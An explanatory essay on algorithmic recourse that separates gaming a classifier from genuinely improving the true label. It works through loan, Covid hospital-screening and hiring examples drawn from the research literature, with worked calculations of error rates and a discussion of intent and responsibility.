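# Gaming versus genuine change in algorithmic recourse

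## What does it mean to change a classifier's output but not the true label?

Algorithmic recourse is advice to a person whom a classifier has rejected on what to change so that it accepts them next time. A classifier here is a program that sorts people into two groups using recorded facts about them, such as applicants who do or do not get a loan, or patients who do or do not qualify for surgery. Researchers have mostly judged recourse advice by whether following it flips the decision. But a loan decision can flip either because the applicant has become more likely to repay or because they have changed the recorded facts while their chances of repaying stayed the same.

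### A rejected applicant

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of a loan applicant who earns $75,000 a year and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender's classifier adds the salary to five times the bank balance and approves the loan if the total reaches $225,000. This applicant's total is $75,000 + 5 × $25,000 = $200,000, so the lender refuses the loan.

The salary and the balance are the applicant's *features*, X₀. The classifier f turns them into a *prediction*, +1 for a loan and −1 for a refusal. The prediction stands in for the *true label* Y, the real-world fact the lender wants to know, which here is whether the applicant would repay. Among people with the same salary and balance, some would repay and others would default. The *label probability* of a person with features x is the share of people with those features who would repay, P(Y = +1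 | X₀ = x), where P describes the population before anyone received advice. The *decision boundary* is the set of points where the classifier switches from refusal to approval. In this example, it is the line where the salary plus five times the balance equals $225,000.

A loss function assigns a penalty to each pair of prediction and true label. The simplest is the 0/1 loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct prediction. A classifier's *risk* is its expected loss over the population, so with 0/1 loss the risk is the error rate. Suppose that 30 per cent of the people with our applicant's features would repay. A lender who accepts all of them is wrong 70 per cent of the time, and a lender who refuses all of them is wrong 30 per cent of the time, so refusing them is better. The *Bayes-optimal classifier* accepts wherever the label probability is at least one half and rejects wherever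 it is lower. No other classifier that uses the same features has a lower risk. Where the label probability varies smoothly, it equals one half along this classifier's boundary, so a prediction there is right no more often than a coin toss. In *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023) compute the risk both without recourse, on the original population, and with recourse, on the population after people have acted.

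### Advice that aims at the prediction

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that the refused applicant should get a *counterfactual explanation*: your income is £30,000, and with £45,000 you would have had the loan. As an optimisation problem, the explanation for a person with features x₀ is the point z that solves

minimise c(x₀, z) over all z such that f(z) = +1,

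where c(x₀, z) is the cost of moving from x₀ to z. Wachter and colleagues used a distance for the cost. They added up the changes in the separate features, after dividing each by how much that feature typically varies in the population. Since larger moves cost more, the cheapest point lies on the decision boundary, and the person moves just far enough to get through. For the applicant above, Karimi and colleagues' calculation gives a balance of $30,000, since 75,000 + 5 × 30,000 = 225,000. By salary alone the applicant would need $100,000.

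A counterfactual explanation describes the classifier, so it can be correct even when the classifier is wrong about the world. Wachter and colleagues stress that it concerns the decision-maker's beliefs, which "need not reflect reality". If a decision-maker trusted people because they were Capricorns, a counterfactual about star signs would be correct. Wachter and colleagues wanted rejected people to be able to understand and contest decisions as well as reverse them, and an accurate description of the classifier helps people contest its decisions. When they tried the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' grades, the counterfactuals for black students changed their race to white. Nobody can act on that, but it is evidence that the network's score depended on race.

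A true statement about what would have changed a result can still be poor advice. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) gives the example of a student who fails an exam with five correct answers. Different answers to questions 3 and 6 would have raised the score to seven, which is a pass, but knowing this is of little use to a student who retakes the exam the following week.

Karimi and colleagues found a further fault. A counterfactual explanation treats features as if a person could set each one separately, whereas in the world one change brings others with it. Their remedy, *causal recourse*, rests on a *structural causal model*. This is a set of variables with one equation for each, which gives the variable's value in terms of its direct causes and a noise term for everything unobserved. In the loan example people save three tenths of their salary, so

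balance := 0.3 × salary + U,

where U differs from person to person. An action is then an intervention on the model, in the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's *do-operator*: do(salary := 85,000) deletes the equation for salary, puts the fixed value in its place and leaves every other equation as it was.

Three steps give the result for this applicant. From the observed figures, U must be 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500. Set the salary to 85,000. Recompute the balance, which comes to 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000. The lender's total is now 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, and the loan goes through. A raise of $10,000 is enough, and by Karimi and colleagues' measure it costs the applicant about half as much as adding $5,000 to the balance directly. Causal recourse is the action a that solves

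minimise cost(a) over feasible actions a such that f(features after a) = +1,

or, in versions that allow for uncertainty, such that acceptance has at least a chosen probability.

Side effects can also work against the applicant. In *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026) describe a lender who wants income to exceed spending by one unit, and an applicant with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5. An analyst who ignores the effect of income on spending would recommend raising income by half a unit. But if people spend a share α of any extra income, the applicant needs 1/(2(1 − α)) units more, and if they spend all of it, no raise is enough.

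Although causal recourse is more realistic, its condition is still that the output of the classifier f changes. Karimi and colleagues' loan model includes salary, balance and the classifier's output, but not repayment. They note that an applicant might raise the balance by borrowing from family, and $5,000 from a relative brings the total to $225,000 just as $5,000 of savings would. The optimisation problem cannot account for whether the relative's money makes the bank's loan any safer.

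König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, distinguish *acceptance*, where the prediction becomes favourable, from *improvement*, where the true label, or its probability, becomes more favourable. Counterfactual explanations and causal recourse both aim only at acceptance, and König and colleagues propose improvement-focused causal recourse, which aims to improve the true label. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, find that recourse methods still typically optimise only for the prediction. By that standard, advice to open dummy credit card accounts succeeds if it raises the applicant's credit score, even though the applicant is no more likely to repay.

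### Causes and effects of the true label

Whether an action brings improvement depends on how the feature and the true label are causally connected. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, imagine a software company that screens applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Suppose the contributors in the company's data are the better engineers. Two causal models fit that fact, and a classifier trained on past applicants could look the same under both. In one, contributing teaches people to program, so contributions X appear in the equation for skill Y. In the other, skilled people are more inclined to contribute, so Y appears in the equation for X.

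Suppose an applicant increases their contributions. If contributing builds skill, the higher value enters the equation for skill, and skill goes up. If skill leads to contributing, the intervention removes the equation that made contributions depend on skill, and skill stays the same. A feature that influences the true label is a *cause variable*, and a feature that the true label influences is an *effect variable*. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a master's degree in software engineering, which imparts knowledge, with activity on the code-hosting site GitHub, which tools can inflate by automatically generating daily entries. A classifier may give weight to both because both predict skill.

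Whether a person improves depends on which variable they act on, so a classifier built on effect variables doesn't always reward empty changes. Miller and colleagues construct a case in which the classifier uses only an effect variable, yet people improve because changing the cause and the effect together is easier for them than changing the effect alone.

### Compliant and defiant responses

An action on a cause variable changes the label probability, but to what value? Fokkema and colleagues single out two extreme cases. Let X be the person's new features, and let Q be the joint distribution of original features, new features and labels once people have acted. A response is

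- *compliant* if Q(Y | X₀, X) = P(Y | X);
- *defiant* if Q(Y | X₀, X) = P(Y | X₀).

Both lines have the same left-hand side, the label distribution of people who began at X₀ and are now at X. On the right, P(Y | X) is the label distribution of people in the original population who had the features X all along, and P(Y | X₀) is the distribution for those who had the old features.

Suppose, as before, that 30 per cent of people with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 repay, and that 50 per cent of people with the same salary and a balance of $30,000 do. The applicant adds $5,000 and gets the loan. If the response is compliant, the chance of repayment rises to 50 per cent, the same as for anyone who had $30,000 to begin with. If the response is defiant, it stays at 30 per cent. Neither probability determines whether a particular applicant will repay. After a defiant response, 30 in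 a hundred such applicants repay anyway, and the lender makes no mistake in accepting them, while 50 in a hundred default even after a compliant response.

"Compliant" and "defiant" refer to an expectation about labels, not to a person's attitude to the advice. The expectation, which Fokkema and colleagues call naive, is that somebody who takes on the features X also takes on the label distribution that goes with them. It is fairly common in the field. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), for example, describes recourse recommendations as meant to preserve the relation between features and true outcome. An applicant who follows the lender's recommendation exactly, and gets the $5,000 from a relative, can still be a defiant case. So can a hospital visitor who takes cough drops and passes a symptom-based Covid screen.

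Fokkema and colleagues use a separate variable, B, which equals 1 if a person receives the advice and carries it out, and 0 otherwise. The probability that B = 1 may depend on the person's features. Everyone might follow the advice, or only people close to the boundary, or the probability might shrink with distance from the boundary. Someone who ignores the advice has X = X₀. The two definitions coincide for that person, so ignoring the advice does not make a response defiant.

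*Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) works out when each extreme holds. In its model, some causes of the true label are among the features and others are hidden. If the classifier uses only features that correlate with the hidden causes but do not themselves affect the label, people who change those features keep their original label, which is the defiant case. If it uses only features that cause the label, and these are statistically independent of the hidden causes, people who change their features to X have the same label distribution as people who were already at X, because both groups have the same mix of hidden causes. This is the compliant case. König and colleagues (2025) reverse this result in their summary, saying that improvement alters the relation between features and label and that gaming (the usual word for changing the prediction without the label)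 leaves it intact.

### Between the extremes and outside them

Independence from hidden causes is a demanding condition, and when it fails, a real change can move the label probability to some third value. Suppose a larger balance raises the probability of repayment by 8 percentage points, and careful habits, which the lender does not observe, raise it by another 20. A careless person with the smaller balance repays with a probability of 26 per cent. If a fifth of the people with the smaller balance are careful, 26 + 0.2 × 20 = 30 per cent of that group repay. If four fifths of the people with the larger balance are careful, 26 + 8 + 0.8 × 20 = 50 per cent of that group repay. This gives a causal explanation for the 30 and 50 per cent used earlier.

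Now the applicant puts a $5,000 bonus in the bank and changes nothing else. The lender, who cannot see the applicant's habits, should put the chance of repayment at 26 + 8 + 0.2 × 20 = 38 per cent. The money has helped, so the response is not defiant. But most of the gap between the two groups came from habits, which the bonus did not change, so the response is not compliant either.

Fokkema and colleagues treat such cases as *convex combinations*, which give the compliant value a weight λ between 0 and 1 and the defiant value the remaining weight, 1 − λ. Here λ is 0.4, since 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 30 = 38. The error rate over many such applicants is the same whether each moves two fifths of the way or two fifths comply fully and the rest defy. Results for the two extremes therefore extend to the cases between them, with the same weights.

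A mixture can only reach values between 30 and 50 per cent, but the real probability can fall outside that range. König and colleagues' 2022 paper contains an example of a person who overshoots. Three variables form a chain, X₁ → Y → X₂. At each arrow the value either stays the same or goes up by 1, with equal chances, and X₂ is capped at 2. A person has X₁ = 0 and X₂ = 2, so both steps must have added 1 and Y = 1. The person then sets X₁ to 1. With the noise terms unchanged, Y must become 2, and the features are now (1, 2). Among people who had the features (1, 2) all along, the equations imply that two thirds have Y = 2, although König and colleagues give even odds. The rest have Y = 1 and reached X₂ = 2 at the last step. If Y = 2 is the favourable outcome, the person's probability of it has gone from zero to one, past the two thirds that compliance would give.

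That calculation assumes that the unobserved factors are the same before and after the action. Plečko and colleagues doubt that this is generally true. A student who retakes an exam two weeks later perhaps has the same ability, but has slept a different amount and is under a different amount of stress.

Adapting to a classifier can also lower the probability of a favourable true label. In one simulation, Horowitz and Rosenfeld altered a spam dataset so that increasing one feature helps up to a point and then does harm. They trained a classifier to anticipate that people would adapt, but not that adapting could change the true label. The simulated users moved past the safe range, and the true label changed from favourable to unfavourable in 7.2 per cent of all cases. The relative's $5,000 could have the same effect on the loan applicant if the relative wants it back while the applicant is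 still repaying the bank.

Compliance is in practice a stronger condition than improvement. Any rise in the label probability is an improvement, whereas compliance requires an exact value. A compliant response is an improvement as long as people with the new features repay more often than people with the old ones, as one would expect with a reasonably accurate classifier. With a bad classifier, the advice may lead applicants to features associated with less repayment, and compliance then lowers their chance of repaying. An applicant can also improve without complying. The applicant with the bonus has improved and has the loan, but is still more likely to default than to repay.

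## What happens when a symptom-based Covid classifier tells people how to pass?

Suppose a hospital wants to keep out visitors who have Covid. It admits people with a recent test certificate and uses a classifier to predict whether anyone else is infected. König and colleagues open their 2022 paper with this case, and an appendix gives a causal model of it that is simple enough to work through by hand. They report the fitted classifier, the advice based on it, and the fall in accuracy among people who follow that advice. The other figures below are calculated from the model's equations.

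### The model and the classifier

There are three variables, and for each of them 1 is the favourable value. V is 1 if the visitor is fully vaccinated, Y is 1 if the visitor is free of Covid, and S is 1 if the visitor has no symptoms. The equations are

V := U_V,

Y := V + U_Y mod 2,

S := Y + U_S mod 2,

where the noise terms U_V, U_Y and U_S are independent and equal 1 with probabilities 0.5, 0.09 and 0.05. "Mod 2" means that 1 + 1 counts as 0, so a noise term of 1 flips the value it is added to. In other words, half of the visitors are vaccinated, Y is a copy of V with 9 per cent of the values flipped, and S is a copy of Y with 5 per cent flipped. Vaccination is a cause variable and the symptom state is an effect variable.

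König and colleagues drew 2,000 visitors from this model and fitted a logistic regression, a standard method that turns a weighted sum of the features into a score between 0 and 1. The result was

score = σ(−4.3 + 3.7 V + 5.1 S), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The score estimates the label probability (that the visitor is free of Covid), so the hospital should admit people who score at least 0.5. The paper prints the inequality reversed, but its coefficients and its description of who gets in fit the version given here.

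With 20,000 visitors, all the expected numbers are whole. Of the 10,000 unvaccinated visitors, 900 (9 per cent) are free of Covid, and 45 of those (5 per cent) have symptoms anyway. The other 9,100 are infected, and 8,645 of them (95 per cent) have symptoms. So 45 of the 8,690 unvaccinated visitors with symptoms, or 0.5 per cent, are free of Covid. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

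| Visitors | Number | Free of Covid | Label probability | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unvaccinated, symptoms | 8,690 | 45 | 0.5% | 0.01 | reject |
| Unvaccinated, no symptoms | 1,310 | 855 | 65.3% | 0.69 | admit |
| Vaccinated, symptoms | 1,310 | 455 | 34.7% | 0.35 | reject |
| Vaccinated, no symptoms | 8,690 | 8,645 | 99.5% | 0.99 | admit |

The classifier admits everyone without symptoms and rejects everyone with them. Vaccination raises the score but never changes the decision. The classifier is Bayes-optimal for this population because the label probability is above one half for exactly the people without symptoms.

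### The cheapest way in

In the model, changing the symptom state costs 0.1 and changing vaccination status costs 0.5. Unvaccinated visitors with symptoms make up 87 per cent of all rejections.

A counterfactual explanation treats the two features as if each could be changed without affecting the other. Removing the symptoms alone gives a score of 0.69, which is enough to get in, at a cost of 0.1. Vaccination alone gives 0.35, which is too low. Changing both gives 0.99, but at a cost of 0.6. The explanation is therefore that the visitor would have got in without symptoms.

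Causal recourse also accounts for the effects of vaccination on infection and of infection on symptoms. The observed values V = 0 and S = 0 leave two possibilities for the noise terms. Either U_Y and U_S are both 0, and the visitor has Covid with its usual symptoms, or they are both 1, and the visitor does not have Covid but has symptoms from another cause. Setting V to 1 gives S = 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 in the first case and S = 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, which is 1 mod 2, in the second. If the noise terms stay as they were, vaccination is certain to get this visitor in.

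So vaccination is valid causal recourse, but it costs five times as much as do(S := 1), for instance taking cough drops, which also gets the visitor in with certainty. Despite its better causal knowledge, causal recourse therefore recommends suppressing the symptoms, just as the counterfactual explanation does. It would recommend vaccination if that cost less than 0.1, but the reason would be the lower cost and not the protection from Covid.

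### Who gets in after the advice

If the unvaccinated visitor takes the cough drops and comes back to the door, the symptoms are gone, but the probability of being free of Covid is still 0.5 per cent, because nothing in the equation for Y has changed. The naive expectation is that it would rise to 65.3 per cent, the probability for unvaccinated people without symptoms. But most people who were already in that group have no symptoms because they have no infection. By the definitions of Fokkema and colleagues, the response is defiant.

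If all 10,000 rejected visitors do the same, the classifier's error rate rises from 5 to 50 per cent. Before the advice, it turns away 500 people who are free of Covid (45 unvaccinated and 455 vaccinated) and admits 500 who are infected, making 1,000 mistakes among 20,000 visitors. After the advice, nobody has visible symptoms and everybody gets in. The 500 healthy people who had been turned away are now classified correctly, but 9,500 more infected people get in along with the original 500, so the classifier makes 10,000 mistakes.

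If the responses had been compliant, the people who acted would have taken on the label probabilities of the groups they joined. Of the 8,690 unvaccinated visitors, 34.7 per cent, or about 3,018, would have been infected, and of the 1,310 vaccinated ones about 7. With the original 500 that makes 3,525 mistakes, an error rate of about 18 per cent. Even on the naive expectation, then, the advice would have more than tripled the error rate, because it sends most people to a group in which a third are infected. (Fokkema and colleagues' general theorem on error rates assumes a label probability of one half at the decision boundary, which this model with its yes-or-no features does not have.)

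König and colleagues report that, among the people who act, the classifier's accuracy falls from about 95 per cent before the advice to about 5 per cent afterwards. This happens because the prediction changes for all of them while their true labels stay the same, so each correct decision becomes a mistake and each mistake becomes correct. With compliant responses, accuracy in this group would have fallen only to about 70 per cent.

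The hospital could make matters worse by promising to admit anyone who follows its advice. König and colleagues call such a guarantee "a binding commitment to misclassification", because it requires the decision-maker to accept people it has good reason to reject. Here the hospital would have to admit 9,500 more infected visitors. Without the promise, the advice works only until the hospital retrains its classifier.

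### What vaccination would do

Suppose instead that the 8,690 unvaccinated visitors with symptoms get vaccinated, and that the noise terms again keep their values. None of them then has symptoms, and 8,645 are free of Covid. The label probability rises from 0.5 to 99.5 per cent. This equals the probability among vaccinated people without symptoms, the group they have joined, so the response is compliant.

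The error rate stays at 5 per cent. The classifier uses only symptoms, so it is wrong exactly when symptoms and infection disagree, which happens for 5 per cent of people whether or not they are vaccinated. But the number of infected people among the 20,000 falls from 10,000 to 1,400. The error rate does not reflect this benefit because it counts only wrong decisions.

An obvious objection to this calculation is that a vaccine does not cure an existing infection. A visitor who is turned away with Covid on Monday and vaccinated that afternoon still has Covid in the evening. The probability of being free of it is still 0.5 per cent, and the visitor still has a cough, so the classifier would reject them again with a score of 0.35. Vaccination would therefore be even less useful than cough drops for getting in on the same day.

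The example makes sense if the label after the action refers to a later visit. Vaccination can then prevent an infection the visitor would otherwise have had by then. König and colleagues seem to have this in mind later in the paper, when they describe the recommendation as a way to lower the risk of infection. But their equations have no time index, so the visit at which the classifier rejects someone and the visit at which it admits them look like the same event.

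Other work on recourse makes the delay explicit. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) describes a woman who is refused a loan at time t and advised to get a degree. If the degree takes τ steps, it has its causal effect at t + τ, and the problem is to find the lowest-cost action that leads to acceptance at that later time. *The Importance of Time in Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Beretta and Cinquini, 2023) reports an experiment based on German credit data, in which a causal model without response times could recommend actions that look optimal but would take too long for most purposes. Vaccination would likewise take too long for someone who wants to see a relative in hospital this afternoon, whereas cough drops work at once. The vaccination's cost of 0.5 would have to include that wait.

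If the label belongs to a later visit, the noise terms may not keep their values either, for the reason Plečko and colleagues gave about retaken exams. U_Y includes whom a person has met recently, and some weeks later they will have met other people. In their 2025 paper, König and colleagues treat this as a separate assumption, under which the unobserved causes are drawn again after the action. Their example is a patient in a closed psychiatric facility who applies to spend a day outside. The decision depends on the patient's risk of self-harm that day, which may be affected by something like the weather, and the weather can change from one day to the next.

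With fresh noise, a newly vaccinated visitor has a 91 per cent chance of being free of Covid at the later visit. Admission is no longer certain, because the chance of having no symptoms is 0.91 × 0.95 + 0.09 × 0.05, or about 87 per cent. Some of the improvement now comes from the passage of time, since an unvaccinated person who does nothing and returns at the later date has a 9 per cent chance of being free of Covid, up from 0.5 per cent. The effect of the vaccine is the difference between 9 and 91 per cent. Someone who relies on cough drops at the later visit gets in, but has a 9 per cent chance of being free of Covid. The outcomes of vaccination and cough drops therefore still differ under fresh noise, though the numbers are less extreme.

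Fresh noise also avoids an odd implication of the equation for Y, which is that the vaccine causes infection in 9 per cent of people. When U_Y equals 1, the label is the opposite of the vaccination status, so in the calculation with fixed noise, the 45 unvaccinated visitors who were free of Covid became infected once they were vaccinated. The observed frequencies do not require this. They would be the same if the vaccine protected 82 per cent of people, 9 per cent caught Covid with or without it, and the remaining 9 per cent stayed free of it either way. The probability that an infected, unvaccinated person is someone the vaccine protects would then be 82/91, so the rejected visitor's label probability after vaccination would be about 90 per cent instead of 99.5. Data on who is vaccinated, infected and coughing fit both models equally well, so the figure of 99.5 per cent depends on the choice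 of equation. The result for cough drops is the same under both models, because suppressing a symptom doesn't change whether someone is infected.

### How much the numbers depend on the model

Symptoms predict infection unusually well in this model. They are present in 95 per cent of infected visitors, and accuracy can fall from 95 to 5 per cent only because symptoms predict so well at the start. Real airport checks have caught far fewer infected people. *Assessment of fever screening at airports in detecting domestic passengers* compared fever checks in the Japanese prefecture of Okinawa with the region's case records from May 2020 to March 2021. At least 122 infected people arrived by air, and the checks picked out ten suspected cases, so they caught at most about 8 per cent. A check that already misses more than nine in ten infected people loses little accuracy when some of them suppress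 a fever.

The model also assumes that half of all visitors are infected. Once everyone gets in, the error rate equals the infected share, which is why it is 50 per cent. Infection among real travellers was much rarer. *Risk Assessment and Management of COVID-19 Among Travelers* (Dollard, Griffin and colleagues, 2020) reports that American airports screened 766,044 arriving passengers between January and September 2020, and that the programme led to nine positive tests, about one for every 85,000 people. Screening missed many infections, and few passengers with symptoms were tested, so this is not an estimate of how many were infected, but the share was surely far below half.

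If a smaller share of visitors is infected, cough drops can even lower the error rate. Suppose that one visitor in a hundred has Covid and that symptoms are as informative as before. Rejecting everyone with symptoms then misclassifies 5 per cent of visitors, nearly all of them healthy people with a cough, while admitting everyone misclassifies only 1 per cent. If all the rejected visitors took cough drops, the error rate would fall from 5 to 1 per cent, even though every infected visitor would be admitted. The 0/1 loss counts turning away a healthy visitor as just as bad as letting in an infected one, but a hospital would hardly agree. The number of infected people admitted is more useful to a hospital, and cough drops raise it twentyfold in both versions of the example, from 5 per cent of the infected to all of them.

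### A traveller from Wuhan

People have suppressed symptoms to get past health checks without any advice from a classifier. In January 2020, a woman flew from Wuhan to France when the airport was already scanning passengers for fever. The BBC's *Coronavirus* quotes what she wrote on WeChat. She had a low fever and a cough just before leaving, so she took medicine to reduce the fever and kept checking her temperature. "Luckily I managed to get it down and my exit was smooth," she wrote.

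The post spread quickly, and the Chinese embassy in Paris traced her and asked her to contact the medical services. By then she had no symptoms, and she said the health authorities told her not to get tested for that reason, according to *Coronavirus*, a report for The Independent (Tidman, 2020). Neither report gives a test result, so we don't know whether she had the virus or just a cold when she passed the airport check. The medicine lowered the temperature that the scanner measured but did not change whether she was infected, so the response was defiant even if she never had the virus.

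Her case was not new. The review *Exit and Entry Screening Practices for Infectious Diseases among Travelers* cites a study of the SARS outbreak that lists fever medicine, taken to conceal a fever, as one reason screening may have failed. Often people may take such medicine without intending to deceive anyone. *Fever screening during the influenza (H1N1-2009) pandemic at Narita International Airport, Japan* (Nishiura and Kamiya, 2011) looked at nine passengers with confirmed swine flu. Five had taken ordinary cold or cough remedies containing a fever reducer, starting between 20 hours and two days before they landed. Only two of the nine had a temperature of 38°C or more on arrival. The study doesn't record why they took the medicine, but people with flu commonly take it to feel better. Nine cases are also too few to tell how many fevers the medicine hid.

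Some people in the original population already suppress their symptoms this way. If a hospital trains a classifier on its past visitors, some of the infected ones without symptoms will have taken something for their cough, and the classifier's measured error rate already includes them. In the toy model, they would be among the 5 per cent of infected people who have no symptoms. Fokkema and colleagues likewise assume, in general terms, that any gaming that happens without recourse is part of the distribution P, and that recourse gives people an opportunity they did not have before.

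The traveller found the opportunity by herself, since anyone can guess what a thermal scanner measures, but she did not know beforehand whether a lower temperature would be enough. A visitor who receives recourse from the hospital knows which feature to change and that changing it will be enough, even if the classifier uses many features and nobody could guess which of them matters. After the traveller's post, Chinese embassies urged citizens to comply with the screening, as South China Morning Post's *Chinese told to comply with airport coronavirus checks after woman 'evaded' screening* reported. In the hospital example, the hospital's own screening system gives the instruction to hide the symptom to every visitor it turns away, including those who would otherwise have gone home.

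## Is a person who follows the advice in good faith gaming the classifier?

Suppose the hospital tells a rejected visitor that she would get in without symptoms, and she takes this as a request. She buys cough drops, comes back and gets in. Much of the literature would call this gaming, because the prediction has changed and the true label has not. In everyday speech, though, people who game a system want something they know they should not have, and she was only trying to do what she thought the hospital had asked. The word "gaming" conflates what a person intends with what the action does to the true label.

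### Four combinations

Either intention can go with either effect.

| | True label improves | True label stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Person cares only about being accepted | A student studies only to pass an exam, and learns the subject | A job applicant uses a tool to fill a GitHub profile with daily entries |
| Person wants to meet the requirement behind the decision | A job applicant takes a degree to become a better programmer | A visitor takes cough drops because she trusts the hospital's advice |

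The student is the least familiar case because the motive is the one people associate with gaming, but the result is what the examiner hoped for. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) put "games" in quotation marks when they mention such a student, and they leave the case out of their model, which covers only behaviour changes that don't affect the true label.

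A survey in Kenya and Tanzania, where many people borrow through their phones, found that qualifying for a larger loan was one of the five most common reasons people gave for saving money in digital accounts. People who save for this reason may care only about the loan. But if the savings help them get through a bad month, they are more likely to repay, and the lender benefits whatever their motive was.

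### A definition without intent

Miller and colleagues' definition of gaming depends only on the effect. In Miller and colleagues' model, everybody cares about the classifier's output and nothing else. A person with features x chooses the action a that maximises

f(x + a) − c(a; x),

the output after the action minus the cost of the action. Let Δ(x, f) be the features the person ends up with. The improvement among people who start with features x is then

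I(f; x) = E[Y_{X := Δ(x, f)} | X = x] − E[Y | X = x].

The first term is a counterfactual, the average true label that people with features x would have if they changed those features to Δ(x, f). The second term is their average true label if they do nothing. I(f) is the average of I(f; x) over the whole population. Miller and colleagues say that the classifier incentivises improvement if I(f) is above zero and gaming otherwise.

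Everyone in the model has the same motive, so only the equation for Y separates gaming from improvement. In the Covid model with fixed noise terms, I(f; x) for an unvaccinated visitor with symptoms is 0.005 − 0.005 = 0 if the visitor takes cough drops, and 0.995 − 0.005 = 0.99 if the visitor gets vaccinated. The value is 0.99 whether the visitor wants the protection or resents the vaccine and gets it only to see a relative.

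Miller and colleagues' case of a classifier that uses only an effect variable shows how a person can improve without meaning to. The equations are X := U_X, Y := X + U_Y and Z := Y + U_Z, and the classifier's output is simply Z. They leave the costs general, but numbers make the choice easier to follow. Let the cost of raising X by a and Z by b be

½(1.25a² − 1.5ab + 1.25b²).

Because the middle term is negative, changing X and Z together has a lower cost than the sum of the costs of changing each alone. Someone who raises only Z does best with b = 0.8, at a cost of 0.4 and a net gain of 0.4. Someone who raises X by 0.75 and Z by 1.25 has a cost of 0.625 and a net gain of 0.625. A person who wants only a high output therefore changes both. Because X causes Y, the true label rises by 0.75 as a side effect.

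The definition describes classifiers, so it has some odd consequences when applied to people. If nine out of ten applicants pad their profiles and the tenth takes a degree, I(f) is above zero, and the classifier incentivises improvement even though most of the responses improve nothing. If acting is so burdensome that nobody responds, I(f) is zero, and by the letter of the definition the classifier incentivises gaming.

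Wrongly rejected people are a harder case. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) defines gaming as strategic behaviour that makes people appear more eligible than they are. In the Covid model, the hospital turns away 500 healthy visitors. If one of them takes cough drops, his true label stays the same, so Miller and colleagues' formula shows no improvement, but he now appears as eligible as he is. The paper treats such responses as corrections of the algorithm's mistakes and counts them among the benefits of disclosure. By its definition, taking cough drops is gaming for the 9,500 infected visitors but a correction for the 500 healthy ones, and nobody can tell the two groups apart without a test.

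### Why Fokkema and colleagues avoid the word

In a footnote, Fokkema and colleagues say they do not describe recourse in terms of gaming because users may follow a recommendation in good faith and still not change their label probability. Their own term, "defiant", is hardly neutral either, but they mention attempts to game the system as just one cause of a defiant response.

Intent makes no difference to the classifier's error rate. If 9,500 infected visitors get into the hospital, the number of mistakes is the same whether they meant to trick the hospital or were following its advice in good faith. But intent does affect the remedy. Better advice helps with visitors who trust the hospital, because they will get vaccinated if it recommends that instead. Visitors who care only about getting in, and know that cough drops work, will take them whatever the hospital recommends. To stop them,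 the hospital would have to change the classifier or keep its workings secret.

Intent also affects who can be blamed. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that people often use "gaming" and "improvement" as moral judgements, usually from the standpoint of whoever operates the system. It is awkward for an operator to accuse someone of gaming the system for following the operator's own recommendation.

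### Who answers for official advice?

König and colleagues argue that advice is valuable because it lets people plan, so it must either hold indefinitely or come with a clear expiry date. If the advice does not improve the true label, guaranteeing that it will work commits the institution to misclassifying people, as in the hospital example. Without a guarantee, people may put effort into following the advice and find that the classifier has changed by the time they return. König and colleagues conclude that recourse should improve the true label, because any accurate classifier would then give people who follow it the promised result.

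In one simulation by König and colleagues, an employer's classifier predicts programming skill from causes, such as a university degree, and from GitHub figures, such as the number of commits (saved changes to code). Counterfactual explanations and causal recourse both recommended only changes to the GitHub profile, such as adding more commits. König and colleagues say the employer should honour the offer it has made, even though the applicants remain unqualified.

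The employer seems responsible for the empty commits, because it chose the features and told the applicant that more commits would be enough. The applicant has no data on what predicts skill, and can reasonably assume that an employer who asks for commits has a use for them. An experienced programmer may realise that empty commits prove nothing, and is then acting in less good faith, but the employer still made the offer. The airport made no such offer to the traveller from Wuhan, so she, rather than the airport, is responsible for what she did.

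Expiry dates, which König and colleagues mention, would soften the choice between guaranteeing the advice and wasting people's effort. A hospital that promised to honour its advice for a week would still admit infected visitors, but only for that week, and nobody who acted in time would have wasted their effort.

Improvement does not guarantee acceptance either. In the earlier loan example, a $5,000 bonus raised an applicant's chance of repaying from 30 to 38 per cent, but an accurate lender who accepts people from 50 per cent upwards would still refuse the loan. König and colleagues' claim that any accurate classifier will accept someone who improves holds only if the improvement is large enough, which is why their method includes a target for the probability that the true label becomes favourable.

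Following the advice can also do the person more harm than wasted effort. Fokkema and colleagues point out that when somebody gets a loan through recourse and then defaults, both the lender and the borrower suffer. If the applicant who borrowed $5,000 from a relative to reach the required balance got the loan and defaulted, a guarantee that the advice would work would have protected them from a refusal that would have left them better off.

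*Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) addresses this concern by studying how a decision-maker can choose what to disclose so that people do not harm themselves by acting on it. For a lender, preventing such harm would cover much of what can go wrong. In the hospital, most of the harm falls on patients rather than on the visitor who follows the advice, so the hospital has to consider the patients' interests as well.

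### Contesting a decision and gaming a bad one

A rejected person may want to challenge a decision they think was wrong. König and colleagues call this aim *contestability* and separate it from recourse. To judge whether the decision was correct by the standards of common sense, morality or law, the person needs an explanation that is complete and faithful to the model. Someone who seeks recourse needs a selection of actions that fit how the world works.

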